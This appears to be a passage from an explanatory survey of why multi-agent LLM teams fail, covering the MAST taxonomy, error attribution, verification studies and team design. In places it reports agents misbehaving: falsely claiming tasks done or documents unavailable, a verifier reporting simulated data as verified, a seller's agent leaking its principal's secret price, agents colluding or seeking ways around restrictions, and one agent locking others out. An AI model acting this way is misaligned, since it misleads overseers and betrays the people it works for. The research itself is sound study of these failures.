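In the systems behind MAST, all the agents work for the same user, but when a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's agent, each has its own instructions, documents and interests. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs of this kind. They use the term "principal" for the person or organisation an agent works for.

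Each agent ran in an isolated container with private files, tools and passwords, and could find other agents in a directory and message them. The 488 scenarios ranged from legal work, in which colleagues held different documents for the same case, to contract negotiations between opponents. The agents used recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Shekkizhar and colleagues scored the final product and each agent's conduct separately, and recorded what every agent did in its container. They labelled the runs largely automatically and checked the important labels against these records.

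They arrived at 20 failure modes in four groups. By their own comparison, seven have no counterpart in MAST.

| Group | Modes with a counterpart in MAST | Modes without one |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and delegation | Never contacting an agent that holds needed material; failing to use its reply; changing a condition when delegating | Contacting another agent only if the task's wording prompts it; overlooking a capability one has |
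| Grounding and consistency | Asking another agent about one's own material instead of what it holds; filing before a reply arrives | Declaring a document unavailable without asking the agent that has it; filing a record that conflicts with the other party's; leaving a record that nobody can trace to its authorisation |
| Verification | Never rechecking a claim; treating a report of evidence as the evidence; noticing a contradiction and not acting on it; failing to draw an obvious conclusion | None |
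| Conduct and fidelity | Claiming to have done something one did not do; disclosing private information; following a private instruction against the evidence; looking for a way around a restriction | Colluding against the rules; acting on an approval outside the period when it is valid |

An agent can overlook its own capabilities. In one task, a team had to find out who won the 2026 football World Cup, and only one agent had access to the web. Its built-in browsing tool refused two requests, so it told its colleagues that it had no access, and the team failed. In another run, an agent with the same access sent the request from the command line and found the answer. The first agent's message was false but apparently sincere, and its colleagues could not correct it because they could not see its machine.

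In a run on a legal task, the lead agent wrote a memorandum listing an expert report among the documents "not provided". Another agent in the directory had the report, but the lead had not contacted any other agent. The memorandum still scored 0.75 out of 1. A reader may take such a statement for a deliberate lie, and Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that only records of the agents' actions can show whether it was one. When the agents belong to different companies, each company may have only some of those records.

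They also found that no agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents ran the checks that the task's rules required and sometimes repeated a calculation, but they otherwise accepted each other's claims. The whole group could therefore end up accepting one agent's error.

When agents have different owners, the acts that count as failures also change. MAST treats withholding information as a mistake because the agents are supposed to share a goal. In a negotiation over a commercial lease, the seller's agent was told to keep its lowest acceptable price, $350,000, secret, but it disclosed the figure to the buyer while confirming the terms. The two sides' contracts matched and passed every check on the outcome, but the seller's agent had failed its principal. The definitions of a decisive error discussed earlier apply to a run that either succeeded or failed,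 but whether this run succeeded depends on whose interests one considers.

Shekkizhar and colleagues say that three MAST modes do not arise in their setting: loss of conversation history, conversation reset and step repetition. They argue that these modes assume a shared process, whereas each agent in their setting keeps its own context. This claim seems too strong for step repetition, since their own examples include agents that kept asking the same colleague after hearing that a document was unavailable. They classify this as a failure to use the reply, though they describe their mapping between the two taxonomies as approximate.

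### Why a label does not identify the cause

A MAST annotator labels the run as a whole. An annotator could reasonably give the museum run four labels, one for each of its first four steps: disobeying the task specification, withholding information, failing to ask for clarification and incomplete verification. The Orchestrator's request at step 1 is responsible for the failure under most of the definitions of responsibility, but the list of labels gives no reason to blame it rather than the other three mistakes.

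*AgentRx* (2026) introduces a method for finding the critical step in a failed run, but it could not use MAST to measure accuracy because the MAST data do not label the critical step. The data also do not label the responsible agent, so a developer can learn from them that verification often fails in a system, but not which agent's check to repair.

In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that can consult a stronger model, an automatic judge records every MAST failure mode present in a failed run and then picks one as primary. A human annotator picked the same primary mode in 35 of 40 runs. According to the study, these labels do not show that particular consultations caused the failures.

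Frequency is also a poor guide to causes, because nearly every failed run contains several mistakes and counting them doesn't show which ones mattered. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to 310 runs in which an agent investigated faults in computer systems. It tested three models in one agent, not a typical team, but the models were newer than those in the original study. Failed runs averaged 2.6 failure modes with Gemini 3 Flash, 4.7 with Kimi K2 and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B.

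Successful runs contained many of the same mistakes. Step repetition, the most common failure mode in the MAST data, appeared in over 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs. Repetition can be useful in this work, since an engineer may check the same measurement several times to see whether a repair has taken effect. Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps less in its failed runs than in its successful ones.

Comparing failed runs with successful ones is more informative than counting labels in failures alone. Sebin and colleagues found incorrect verification 52% more often in Gemini's failed runs than in its successful ones, and they call it the strongest predictor of failure. The same article also lists it among the problems a system can recover from. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a mistake can be more common in failed runs without always causing failure. Hard tasks could also produce both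 more faulty checks and more wrong answers, in which case better checking would help less than the comparison suggests.

A developer can test whether a kind of mistake causes failures by preventing it and measuring whether the system succeeds more often. Cemri and colleagues did something similar by changing the instructions and structure of two systems, with limited gains. But such an experiment, like one that removes an agent from a team, measures an average effect rather than the cause of a particular failure.

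## Was it one agent's mistake, a breakdown between agents, or a missed check?

A list of common mistakes shows a developer what tends to go wrong in a system. To repair the system after a particular failure, the developer also has to know where the error began and why no agent corrected it. One way to find out is to take the first message that contains the error and ask three questions:

1. Did the agent that wrote the message have the information it needed? If not, and another agent had it, communication between the agents broke down.
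2. If the agent had the information, did it use it correctly? If not, the mistake was its own.
3. Did a later agent have both the duty and the means to catch the error? If so, and the error still got through, that agent missed a check.

A run can have more than one of these faults. A missed check explains why an error survived but not where it came from, since the error had to exist before an agent could miss it. To work as a check, an agent needs both the duty to look for errors and the means to find them. A reviewer that must verify every figure but has no sources cannot do its job, and an agent that has the sources but only formats the report has no reason to look for errors. If no agent has both, the team has no working check, and the fault lies in its design. Chen and colleagues likewise blame a verifier only when catching the error was explicitly its job.

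The question about information comes first because nobody can judge an agent's choice without knowing what it had seen. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) make a similar point about whole systems in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. If two systems differ in both what their agents can look up and how they work together, comparing the systems cannot show which difference mattered. In a single run, missing information can look like poor reasoning. Chen and colleagues re-ran the system behind one Who&When case to recover the agents' inputs, which largely resolved an ambiguous failure.

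An agent that lacks information can still make its own mistake by inventing it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that passed placeholder text to a tool instead of a real Google Maps access key. Continuing without the key was the agents' mistake, even though its absence was not their fault.

Wang and colleagues used rules similar to these three questions to sort 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When. They had Claude read each run in full and record the earliest fault that led to the failure. In 75 runs the fault was an agent's own. The agent made a wrong decision despite adequate information in 40 of these, made something up in 25, and misread or dropped an observation in 10. The fault was in a handoff or the original task description in 12 runs, and in tools or outside systems in the other eight. No person has checked these labels,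 and Wang and colleagues say that the kind of fault was among the hardest things to label. The counts suggest that individual mistakes start most failures in these collections.

### The same wrong number with different causes

In the museum run, the wrong number first appears in the Searcher's report. The Orchestrator knew that the user meant the financial year but the Searcher didn't, so communication between them broke down. The Checker wasn't responsible for catching this and had no means to, so it did not miss a check.

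The Orchestrator's omission was also a mistake, of course, and most breakdowns involve one. The separate category is useful because it tells the developer that the agent with the wrong number did what it was asked, so a more capable Searcher might have sent the same figure. Different circumstances would change the diagnosis without changing a word of the Searcher's message:

| Request to the Searcher | What the Checker has | Diagnosis |
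|---|---|---|
| "Visitors in 2019" | The calculation | Breakdown between agents |
| "Visitors in financial year 2019" | The calculation | The Searcher's mistake |
| "Visitors in financial year 2019" | The user's question, the Searcher's source, and instructions to compare them | The Searcher's mistake and a missed check |

Wrong numbers also become harder to recognise as agents build on them. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) gives the example of a Researcher's report that puts Boeing's cost of goods sold at $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. An Analyst uses the figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, and a Writer attributes the increase to supply-chain problems. A Reviewer with no source documents can check only whether the text is consistent with itself, so it finds no error and approves the text.

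Singh and Pawar created 346 errors of this kind by changing figures in the Researcher's finished report before the Analyst received it. The Researcher had done nothing wrong, but a trace that began with the Analyst's input would make it appear to be at fault.

### A published run that ended in a crash

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Who&When run in which the team needed a list of series with their ratings and numbers of seasons. At step 4, the WebSurfer returned a page of search results without extracting any of this information. The Who&When annotators marked that step as the decisive error. The WebSurfer then clicked on the same page repeatedly and got the same view each time.

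The trace does not include the WebSurfer's exact input, so the developer has to infer whether it had the information it needed. It probably did, because the Orchestrator later sent more specific instructions and the WebSurfer kept clicking. That points to a mistake by the WebSurfer or a limit on what it could do with a browser. The Orchestrator was responsible for noticing the problem and able to do so. Its new instructions suggest that it did notice, but they didn't fix the problem. Bi and colleagues consider this inability to recover more decisive than the mistake at step 4.

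The run then ended for a reason that fits none of the three diagnoses. The model provider's content filter rejected a request the Orchestrator made while updating its progress ledger, and the program crashed. Wang and colleagues searched all 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When for this crash and found it in 26. In 25 of those, the surrounding software printed a final answer that no agent had written. A developer should therefore check that the agents were still running at the end before asking which one went wrong.

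### What separates failed debates from successful ones

If most failures begin with an individual mistake, it matters how often successful runs contain such mistakes too. Pitre, Hou and colleagues compared failed and successful runs of debating teams in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Each agent first answers the question alone, then sees the other agents' answers, explanations and stated confidence, and can revise its own answer. The debate ends when the agents agree or, after at most five rounds, when a moderator chooses an answer. Some teams instead had a supervisor that asked follow-up questions and made the final decision.

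The questions came from eight collections covering finance, medicine, ethics, general knowledge, programming and facts spread over several documents. Of 7,300 debates, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. Pitre and colleagues built their taxonomy from the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round.

The researchers fixed six broad categories in advance and derived the finer labels from the debates. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, summarised each failure and proposed three to eight tags with supporting evidence. The researchers merged near-duplicates, sorted the tags into the categories with the model's help, and grouped those that did not fit to check for missing labels. They ended up with about two dozen labels, and one debate can have several.

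To validate the taxonomy, three people read each of 200 failed debates and described the errors without seeing the labels. Pitre and colleagues matched 93.4% of these errors to a fine label and 98.1% to a broad category. The annotators then applied the taxonomy themselves. The overlap between their sets of labels was 0.82 for the broad categories and 0.73 for the fine labels, where 1 would mean identical sets. The automatic labels were then compared with the labels the annotators finally agreed on, and scored 0.91 for the broad categories and 0.84 for the fine labels on F1, a measure that penalises both missing and wrong labels.

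A model listed the errors in 500 successful debates without being given their outcomes, and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. The table compares these debates with 2,277 failed ones from the same six collections, which exclude programming. The ratios come from unrounded rates.

| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery: not correcting an error or keeping a correction | 37% | 94% | 2.6 |
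| Consensus: agreeing or deciding badly | 51% | 93% | 1.8 |
| Coordination: poor moderation, roles or procedure | 14% | 53% | 3.6 |
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Use of tools and evidence | 39% | 38% | 1.0 |
| Communication | 35% | 18% | 0.5 |

Two fine-grained labels stand out. Agents kept a wrong view of the question after a correction in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones, and they agreed too early in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. Pitre and colleagues conclude that success depends on whether agents recover from mistakes, since agents make mistakes in both kinds of debate.

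The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison supports it less strongly than it appears to. A team that ends with the right answer has usually recovered from its errors, so recovery failures are bound to be rarer in successful debates. One label's definition even mentions the correct final answer. The labelling model also received different instructions for the two groups. For failed debates, it was told to assume a failure and focus on communication, coordination, tools and recovery. It may therefore have overlooked reasoning errors, which makes the equal rates of 35% less reliable than they look. For successful debates, it was allowed to report minor problems, which probably explains why communication errors seem more common there. Pitre and colleagues advise interpreting only the large gaps.

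The record of answers gives firmer evidence, because it requires no judgement about errors. Teams kept the right answer about 91% of the time when most agents began with it, but recovered in only about a third of debates when most began with a wrong one. Agents in a correct minority changed the outcome in 5.8% of all debates, and were overridden by a group that ended up wrong in 13.5%. On ethics questions, the figures were 1.9% and 28.8%. Stated confidence was little help in telling who was right, since it averaged 89 out of 100 at the end of wrong debates and 93 at the end of correct ones.

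Larger teams more often overrode a minority of agents that had the right answer. The rate rose from 11.4% with three agents to 17.7% with seven, while the rate at which a correct minority won the team over fell from 7.9% to 2.5%. A larger team is more likely to include an agent with the right answer, which could explain some of the rise but not the fall.

Pitre and colleagues also compared teams that answered the same questions and differed in only one respect. Access to supporting documents had by far the largest effect, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require facts from several documents. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Teams with a supervisor switched between answers less often but failed just as often.

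Assigned roles had no detectable effect either. In the raw scores for one collection, HotpotQA, teams of three scored 71% with roles and 39% with only the question. But the teams with roles could include an "evidence reader" with access to the supporting text, so the gain may have come from better information rather than the roles. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov warn about this confusion.

These results may not carry over to a team like the museum's. In a debate, every agent sees the others' answers and explanations, so information rarely gets lost. Only 29 of the 3,211 failed debates were labeled as having poor information sharing. Five of the seven models that Pitre and colleagues list for the debates had 20 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards. Stronger models might better defend a correct minority answer. The study also leaves out long tasks in which agents work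 mainly through files and tools.

### Do failed runs fail because of bad checks?

Sebin and colleagues called incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure among agents that investigate computer faults. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives rates for the same three models. Incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. The "52%" that Sebin and colleagues report is evidently the difference between the two Gemini 3 Flash rates, in percentage points.

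A faulty check is thus a good warning sign in this kind of work, but that doesn't show that it causes the failures. These were single agents checking their own conclusions, and an agent that submits a wrong diagnosis has usually just approved it, so the faulty check and the failure are almost the same event. The data also don't cover checks by a separate reviewer, because there wasn't one.

The repair that Jha and colleagues tested suggests that the main problem arose earlier. They found that the agents seldom ignored evidence they had, but often had never retrieved the relevant evidence. In the new design, an ordinary program decides which component to inspect next, and the language model judges one component at a time. GPT-5.1's score for naming the faulty component in at least two of three attempts rose from 8.6 to 86.1 out of 100. The design also lets the model revise earlier judgements,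 but most of the improvement remained without this feature. A developer who saw only the correlation might have added a reviewer, which would have lacked the same evidence.

In the runs that Wang and colleagues examined, by contrast, the trace usually contradicted the error before the run ended (68 of 95 cases). In 41 of these, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued anyway. One verifier noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. Better checking could have helped here, though the runs are from older models and nobody has re-run them with a better check.

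### What a useful check requires

Agents often do check their work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), a study of ten agents that work through a command line, reports that checks were right about 93% of the time when they signalled an error, but only about half of the solutions that passed were correct.

A separate reviewer can do better, depending on the model. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had one model solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems and sent the same solutions to three reviewers. The solver could revise each rejected answer once.

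| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52% |
| The same model | 85% | 35% | 58% |
| A mid-sized model from another company | 56% | 2% | 64% |
| A weak model | 4% | 0% | 52% |

The model that reviewed its own work caught the most errors, but its gain of six points could be due to chance. It also rejected 18 correct answers, of which the solver kept 15 and changed three to wrong ones. The reviewer from another company rejected fewer answers and was usually right, but the difference in final accuracy between the two reviewers was not statistically significant in this small pilot.

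Noticing an error is also easier than correcting it. In *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026), when agents changed an answer during debate or self-review, the new answer was wrong in 53% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and the questions. The questions were mostly hard ones in mathematics and science, and the study counts any changed answer as a detected error, even if the agent changed it by chance.

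Models are more likely to correct an error when the checker supplies the missing fact. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) reports that models repaired 80% to 97% of flagged errors when the checker also gave them the correct value from a database. When it gave only a warning, 46% of the regenerated answers were correct. For coding agents, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that telling the agent once which tests had failed achieved about as much as telling it over three rounds only that its work had failed.

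### Repairing the source or the check

A developer who finds both an original mistake and a missed check has to decide which to repair first. A good check can stop errors from several agents, including errors nobody anticipated, but only if it looks for the right thing. Wang and colleagues found incorrect verification in 44 runs, of which 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with an invented fact, six with a corrupted handoff, four with a misread observation and two with a defective task description. Telling the verifier to check more carefully would not cover the invented facts or the corrupted handoffs. It would have had to ask for a source to catch an invented fact, and to compare the task with the user's original question to catch a corrupted handoff.

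Checks also catch only some errors. Tanveer's best reviewer led to a quarter of the wrong answers being corrected (12 of 48). If one agent's habitual mistake causes half of a team's failures, fixing that agent will probably help more than adding a reviewer of this quality. Improving the check is better when the failures come from many unrelated mistakes, provided the reviewer can see evidence that the other agents missed or ignored.

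The check should come early, while the error is still easy to recognise. Singh and Pawar compared a program that checked figures after every handoff with one that checked only the finished report. With checks at every handoff, 16.2% of the inserted errors survived, against 58.4% with only the final check and 60.7% with none. The comparison is biased toward the handoff checks, because they passed corrections to the next agent while the final check could only report errors. But most of the benefit came from the first handoff, where the program recognised 75% of the errors, compared with 11% at the last.

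In the museum run, it is better to fix the original mistake first. If the Orchestrator always passes on the user's exact question, the Searcher will be told which year to report, and the change requires almost no extra work. Giving the Checker the question too would guard against other dropped conditions, but the Checker would still have to send the work back to the Searcher, because only the Searcher has seen the figure for the financial year.

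## Can the design of the team be the real cause?

The museum's Checker did exactly what its role required and still approved a wrong answer. A method that must attribute the failure to one agent and one step can choose only among actions taken during the run, so it cannot select the Checker's role, which the developer wrote before step 1. If the method selects the Checker, the developer may replace it with a stronger model, which will check the same correct division and approve the same wrong answer.

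### How a design leads agents into mistakes

A team's design can leave it unclear which agent decides when work is finished. In ChatDev, a simulated software company, two agents discuss each task, and either can end the conversation by marking the task complete. The chief product officer sometimes did so before they had dealt with all of the user's requirements. An annotator would blame that agent, but ChatDev's rules allowed it to end the discussion.

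Roles can also overlap. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes large teams of coding agents at the software company Cursor, where two planners that did not know about each other would build the same thing in different ways. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that an older version of Cursor's system produced three separate packages for SQL, the database query language, when it tried to recreate the database program SQLite.

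The effect of stopping rules is visible in data from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, the study behind the MAST taxonomy. Cemri and colleagues ran the same 100 programming tasks on ChatDev and on MetaGPT, another simulated software company, with each of two open models. Their automatic annotator found these problems:

| Model | Problem | ChatDev runs | MetaGPT runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Agents do not recognise when to stop | 94 | 3 |
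| Qwen2.5-Coder | Run ends too early | 1 | 47 |
| CodeLlama | Agents do not recognise when to stop | 97 | 76 |
| CodeLlama | Run ends too early | 25 | 26 |

With Qwen2.5-Coder, ChatDev's agents nearly always went on too long, while MetaGPT's often stopped too soon. Someone reading one ChatDev trace would see only an agent that kept talking, and would need the comparison with MetaGPT to suspect the system. The model matters too, since CodeLlama had trouble stopping in both systems.

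### Every agent right and the team wrong

An agent that never received a piece of information may have no correct move. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, proves exactly when this happens. Call each possible state of affairs a world, and let C(x) be the set of actions that would be valid in world x. The agent sees only an observation y, which several worlds may share. It can always act validly if and only if, for every y, those worlds have at least one valid action in common:

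⋂ C(x) ≠ ∅, taken over all worlds x that produce y.

An agent that cannot tell several worlds apart can be sure of acting correctly only if some action is valid in all of them, and if there is such an action, the agent can take it. If there are k such worlds and no two share a valid action, the best success rate the agent can guarantee is 1/k. It achieves this by taking one valid action from each world and choosing among them at random with equal probability.

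The museum's Checker sees 1,200,000 / 300 = 4,000 whether the user meant the calendar year or the financial year. If it must judge the final answer and can only approve or reject, it should approve in one case and reject in the other, so it cannot guarantee better than a 1/2 chance of judging correctly. The Searcher faced the same ambiguity but had a safe action, because reporting both figures would have been right either way. Letting the Checker ask which year the user meant would give it a safe action too.

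Heng tested the limit on 40 tasks in which teams changed a shared setting, undid the change and sometimes applied it again. A model solved all 40 when it was shown the last event. When that event was hidden, it solved 12 to 17, about as many as it would by guessing among three possible values. Longer reasoning, reviewer roles and majority votes did not raise the score significantly above chance, but adding one sentence that stated the event brought it back to 40.

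A team can also break a rule that no agent is responsible for enforcing. In another of Heng's experiments, a planner, an executor and a verifier shared a limit of 20 commands. Each agent had good reasons for the commands it ran, but together they ran about three times that many. The team exceeded the limit in all five runs, and in four of five when the agents could see the running total. When the surrounding software blocked the 21st command, the team stayed within the limit and made as much progress on average.

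An investigator could blame the agent that ran the 21st command, the first over budget, but that agent only did what the one before it had done. Removing any one of the roughly 60 commands would still leave the team far over budget. By Chockler and Halpern's measure, each command has a responsibility of about 1/40, because 39 others would have to be removed before removing that one would bring the team within budget.

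Heng concludes that a shared limit needs an owner, but five runs per version is weak evidence for this. The agents that could see the total had enough information to stop at 20, so a more careful model might have done so without an owner.

### Plans that correct execution cannot save

*When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies plans that fail even though the agents carry them out correctly. For example, a team may search the web as planned and receive valid pages that all lack the evidence it needs. The trace then shows no failed tool call and no action that departs from the plan.

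They call the problem epistemic miscalibration in planning. The planning agent judges whether plan π is feasible using the information I it has so far, written J(π | I). Whether the plan can work depends on the full facts φ, written E(π | φ). The agent is miscalibrated when its confident judgement does not match those facts.

Suppose the museum Orchestrator correctly asks for the financial year, but the only source the Searcher can open lists calendar years. Every search succeeds, but the team never finds the figure. The Orchestrator has no reason to doubt its plan at first, so blaming step 1 would be harsh. It is at fault if it repeats the plan after the searches show that the source lacks the figure. If the team has no other source, the fault is in the design.

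As a remedy, Wang, Jin and colleagues propose having the planner suggest several plans. Three agents with different memories of the run score each plan and predict how the others would score it, and the system favours plans whose scores stay stable. Success rose by an average of 9.75% across six benchmarks. This suggests that planning was a weak point, but it doesn't show how many failures began with an impossible plan. Agents can also agree on an impossible plan if they all lack the same fact.

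### Redesigning two teams while keeping the model

Cemri and colleagues tested design more directly by changing two systems without changing their models. In ChatDev, they rewrote the instructions so that only senior agents could end a discussion, and they told reviewing agents to look for edge cases specific to the task. They also made a separate change to the system's structure, so that work went back through review until the chief technology officer agent was satisfied or the team reached the maximum number of rounds.

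In AG2, the original team had a student and an assistant that could run code. The new instructions added a section on verification. The new structure had a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation.

| System and tasks | Original | New instructions | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, 32 programs to write | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval (short coding problems) | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
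| AG2 with GPT-4, 200 mathematics problems | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.50% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, the same problems | 84.25% | 89.00% | 88.83% |

The largest gain, 15.6 points for ChatDev, is a rise from eight successful programs to 13. Even if the change had no real effect, five tasks that switched between failure and success would all switch in the same direction about one time in 16, so this result is suggestive at best. The AG2 results are firmer because the researchers repeated each test six times. With GPT-4o, both changes produced statistically significant gains, but with GPT-4 only the new instructions clearly helped.

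It is also hard to say which part of a redesign worked. The loop in ChatDev gave the agents more attempts as well as a better stopping rule. The new AG2 instructions added a sentence on what to answer if a problem lacked necessary data, and some of the gain may have come from that sentence.

Most of the ChatDev failures remained with the new structure, and the team still failed on 19 of the 32 programs. In a separate example, a user asked ChatDev for a word game without a fixed word list, and the agents wrote one with a fixed list anyway. Cemri and colleagues conclude that small changes like the new structure are not enough and that teams need a more thorough redesign, which the researchers did not test.

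### Does a team's structure predict how it fails?

If design causes failures, teams with different structures should fail in different ways. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 851 MAST traces by how the agents exchange messages. In ChatDev, where each agent passes its work to the next, information tended to get lost along the way. In Magentic-One, where a central agent directs the others, agents more often failed to check work properly. MetaGPT's agents read from a shared pool of messages, and later agents tended to reinterpret what earlier ones had meant. These differences were far larger than chance would produce.

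The researchers then told a judge which structure a trace came from, how often each failure mode occurs in that structure, and what its typical failures look like. They scored the judge on macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for the 14 modes. With this information, a small model's score rose from 0.173 to 0.350. GPT-5.4 gained much less, from 0.372 to 0.399, perhaps because it could already work out the structure from the trace.

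However, each structure appears in only one system in these data, and Magentic-One answered general questions while the other two wrote programs. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the structure from that of the system's other features or its tasks. The small judge may have benefited mainly from learning what usually goes wrong in ChatDev or MetaGPT. On a different collection, with other systems and injected failures, its score rose only from 0.304 to 0.321.

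Liu and colleagues also ran all four structures they consider within one program, which removes the differences between systems. But they inserted errors into most of those runs, so the runs show little about which failures each structure would produce on its own.

A correct label for the team's structure may still not identify the cause of a failure. In one MetaGPT run, a reviewer asked for tests of interrupted file transfers. The tester instead wrote tests for an unrelated function that squares a number, and they passed the next review. The tester could read the request, so the mistake was its own, and the review failed to catch it. Knowing about the shared pool helps a judge decide where to look, but the tester might have made the same mistake in a different structure.

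### Testing the Checker's role

Correcting one step in a failed run shows whether that run would have succeeded. To test the team's design, a developer changes the role text or the structure, keeps the model, tools and tasks the same, runs many tasks with each version, and compares the failure rates. The developer can start with a role that attribution methods repeatedly identify as the source of failures.

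Suppose a developer corrects step 4 of the museum run so that the Checker rejects the answer because the user asked for the financial year. The run may now succeed, but only because the correction contains a fact the Checker never received. If the developer allows only corrections that the Checker could have made with its own input and role, the Checker still approves the answer. Neither test shows whether giving the Checker a different role would help.

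The developer could instead run four versions of the team. The rates below are invented, except that 18% is the failure rate from the earlier example. In every version, the Checker can return work to the Searcher.

| Checker's instructions | Sees the user's question? | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Check the calculation | No | 18% |
| Compare the figures with the question | No | 18% |
| Check the calculation | Yes | 15% |
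| Compare the figures with the question | Yes | 6% |

The new instructions do not help without the question, and the question alone helps only when the Checker happens to notice the mismatch. A developer who tried only the new instructions would wrongly conclude that the Checker's role did not matter.

Such a test needs many runs. With 20 runs of each version, the first would fail about four times and the last about once, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 115 runs of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had this problem when they compared five ways of coordinating agents on 100 prediction-market questions, using the same model and tools for each. They found no significant difference between any two designs after correcting for the number of comparisons.

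The developer must also include tasks that the old team got right. A team that fails a task 18% of the time will succeed on 82% of re-runs without any redesign, so re-running only the failures would make almost any change look good. Including the earlier successes would also help show whether the redesigned Checker rejects correct answers.

### Would better models make redesign unnecessary?

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not remove these failures, but they tested their redesigns on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* suggests a different future, in which training replaces some roles that developers now write by hand.

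Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) provides some evidence for this view. In the study, teams of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game. One set of instructions only told the agents to form teams, another prescribed the teams, and a third put a chief executive in charge. The choice of instructions made little difference.

The choice of model made a large difference. In teams of 80, agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but few were merged. Agents using newer models merged most of their changes. Those using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely by staying out of each other's files, while those using Sonnet 5 did so even though they shared files. All the games the teams built were bad, even when the agents coordinated better.

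In another experiment, Anthropic divided facts among four agents so that the facts known to all of them favoured the wrong choice. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups using other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Using the best model prevented most of these failures, but so did giving one agent all the facts, which also worked with weaker models.

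Better models may also make the team unnecessary. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026) compares 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark, keeping the prompts, tools and computing budgets the same. The best predictor of whether a team would help was how well a single agent did. Once a single agent performed above a certain level, adding agents was unlikely to improve the result. Switching to one agent is still a design decision, though, and some jobs are too large for one agent.

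Cursor's experience shows that redesign can still help teams of recent models. Lin compared how well the company's old and new systems recreated SQLite from its documentation, given the same models and time limit. The new system passed more of a hidden set of tests with every combination of models. With Grok 4.5, it passed 80% of them in four hours, while the old system was so out of control that Cursor paused it before the second hour. The Decoder reports that the most contested file in the old run had 7,771 conflicting edits, against 47 in the new one. Cursor changed many things at once, so the comparison supports redesign in general more than any particular change. Cursor also sells the new system, so it has an interest in the result.

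Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem gives some support to both sides. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that early attempts to write a computer-checked proof failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. Anthropic solved this by moving to a platform that kept a shared map of what remained to be proved. Dozens of agents then finished the proof in 11 days under a researcher's direction.

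Later, 1,000 agents using an early version of Fable 5.2 reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without that platform or the researcher. One agent led the other 999, and they claimed tasks and shared notes through a general-purpose database. The better model may have made much of the earlier structure unnecessary, but the new team also started with 59 intermediate statements to aim for and 47 results already proved. Design still mattered, because when 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs exhausted its memory, disk space or processing power and had to stop or restart. Martin and colleagues therefore gave each agent its own virtual machine.

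Some assignments are impossible for any model. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language and none aware of the others. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent locked the others out or the conflict was never settled, while 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. But even with a truce, the same program could not be rewritten in three languages at once, and agents that reached a truce often asked a human to step in.

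## How do people assign responsibility, and how far do they agree?

Someone has to read the trace to find out whether a failure began with one agent or with the design of the team. Researchers also depend on human annotators to test automatic methods, because they usually count a method as right when it gives the same answer as an annotator. Reading traces is slow, and careful annotators often disagree about which step the failure began at.

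### Reading one long trace

In a 223-step travel-planning run from LongRCA Bench, an agent recorded nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights. The user wanted a three-day trip for one person from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale for at most $1,200. The final itinerary names a hotel but gives no price, so the annotator has to search backwards through the run. At step 74, the accommodation agent had recorded the hotel as $317 for two nights. The search result at step 72 gives the price without a unit, and only the rules of TravelPlanner, the test set the request came from, state that prices are per night. Two nights therefore cost $634. With $596 for flights, the trip costs $1,230 before food.

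The annotator then has to read on to see whether any agent repaired the error. Here, a verifier approved the budget. The manager later corrected a separate mistake, reducing the allowance for food and activities from $357 to $257, but left the hotel at $317.

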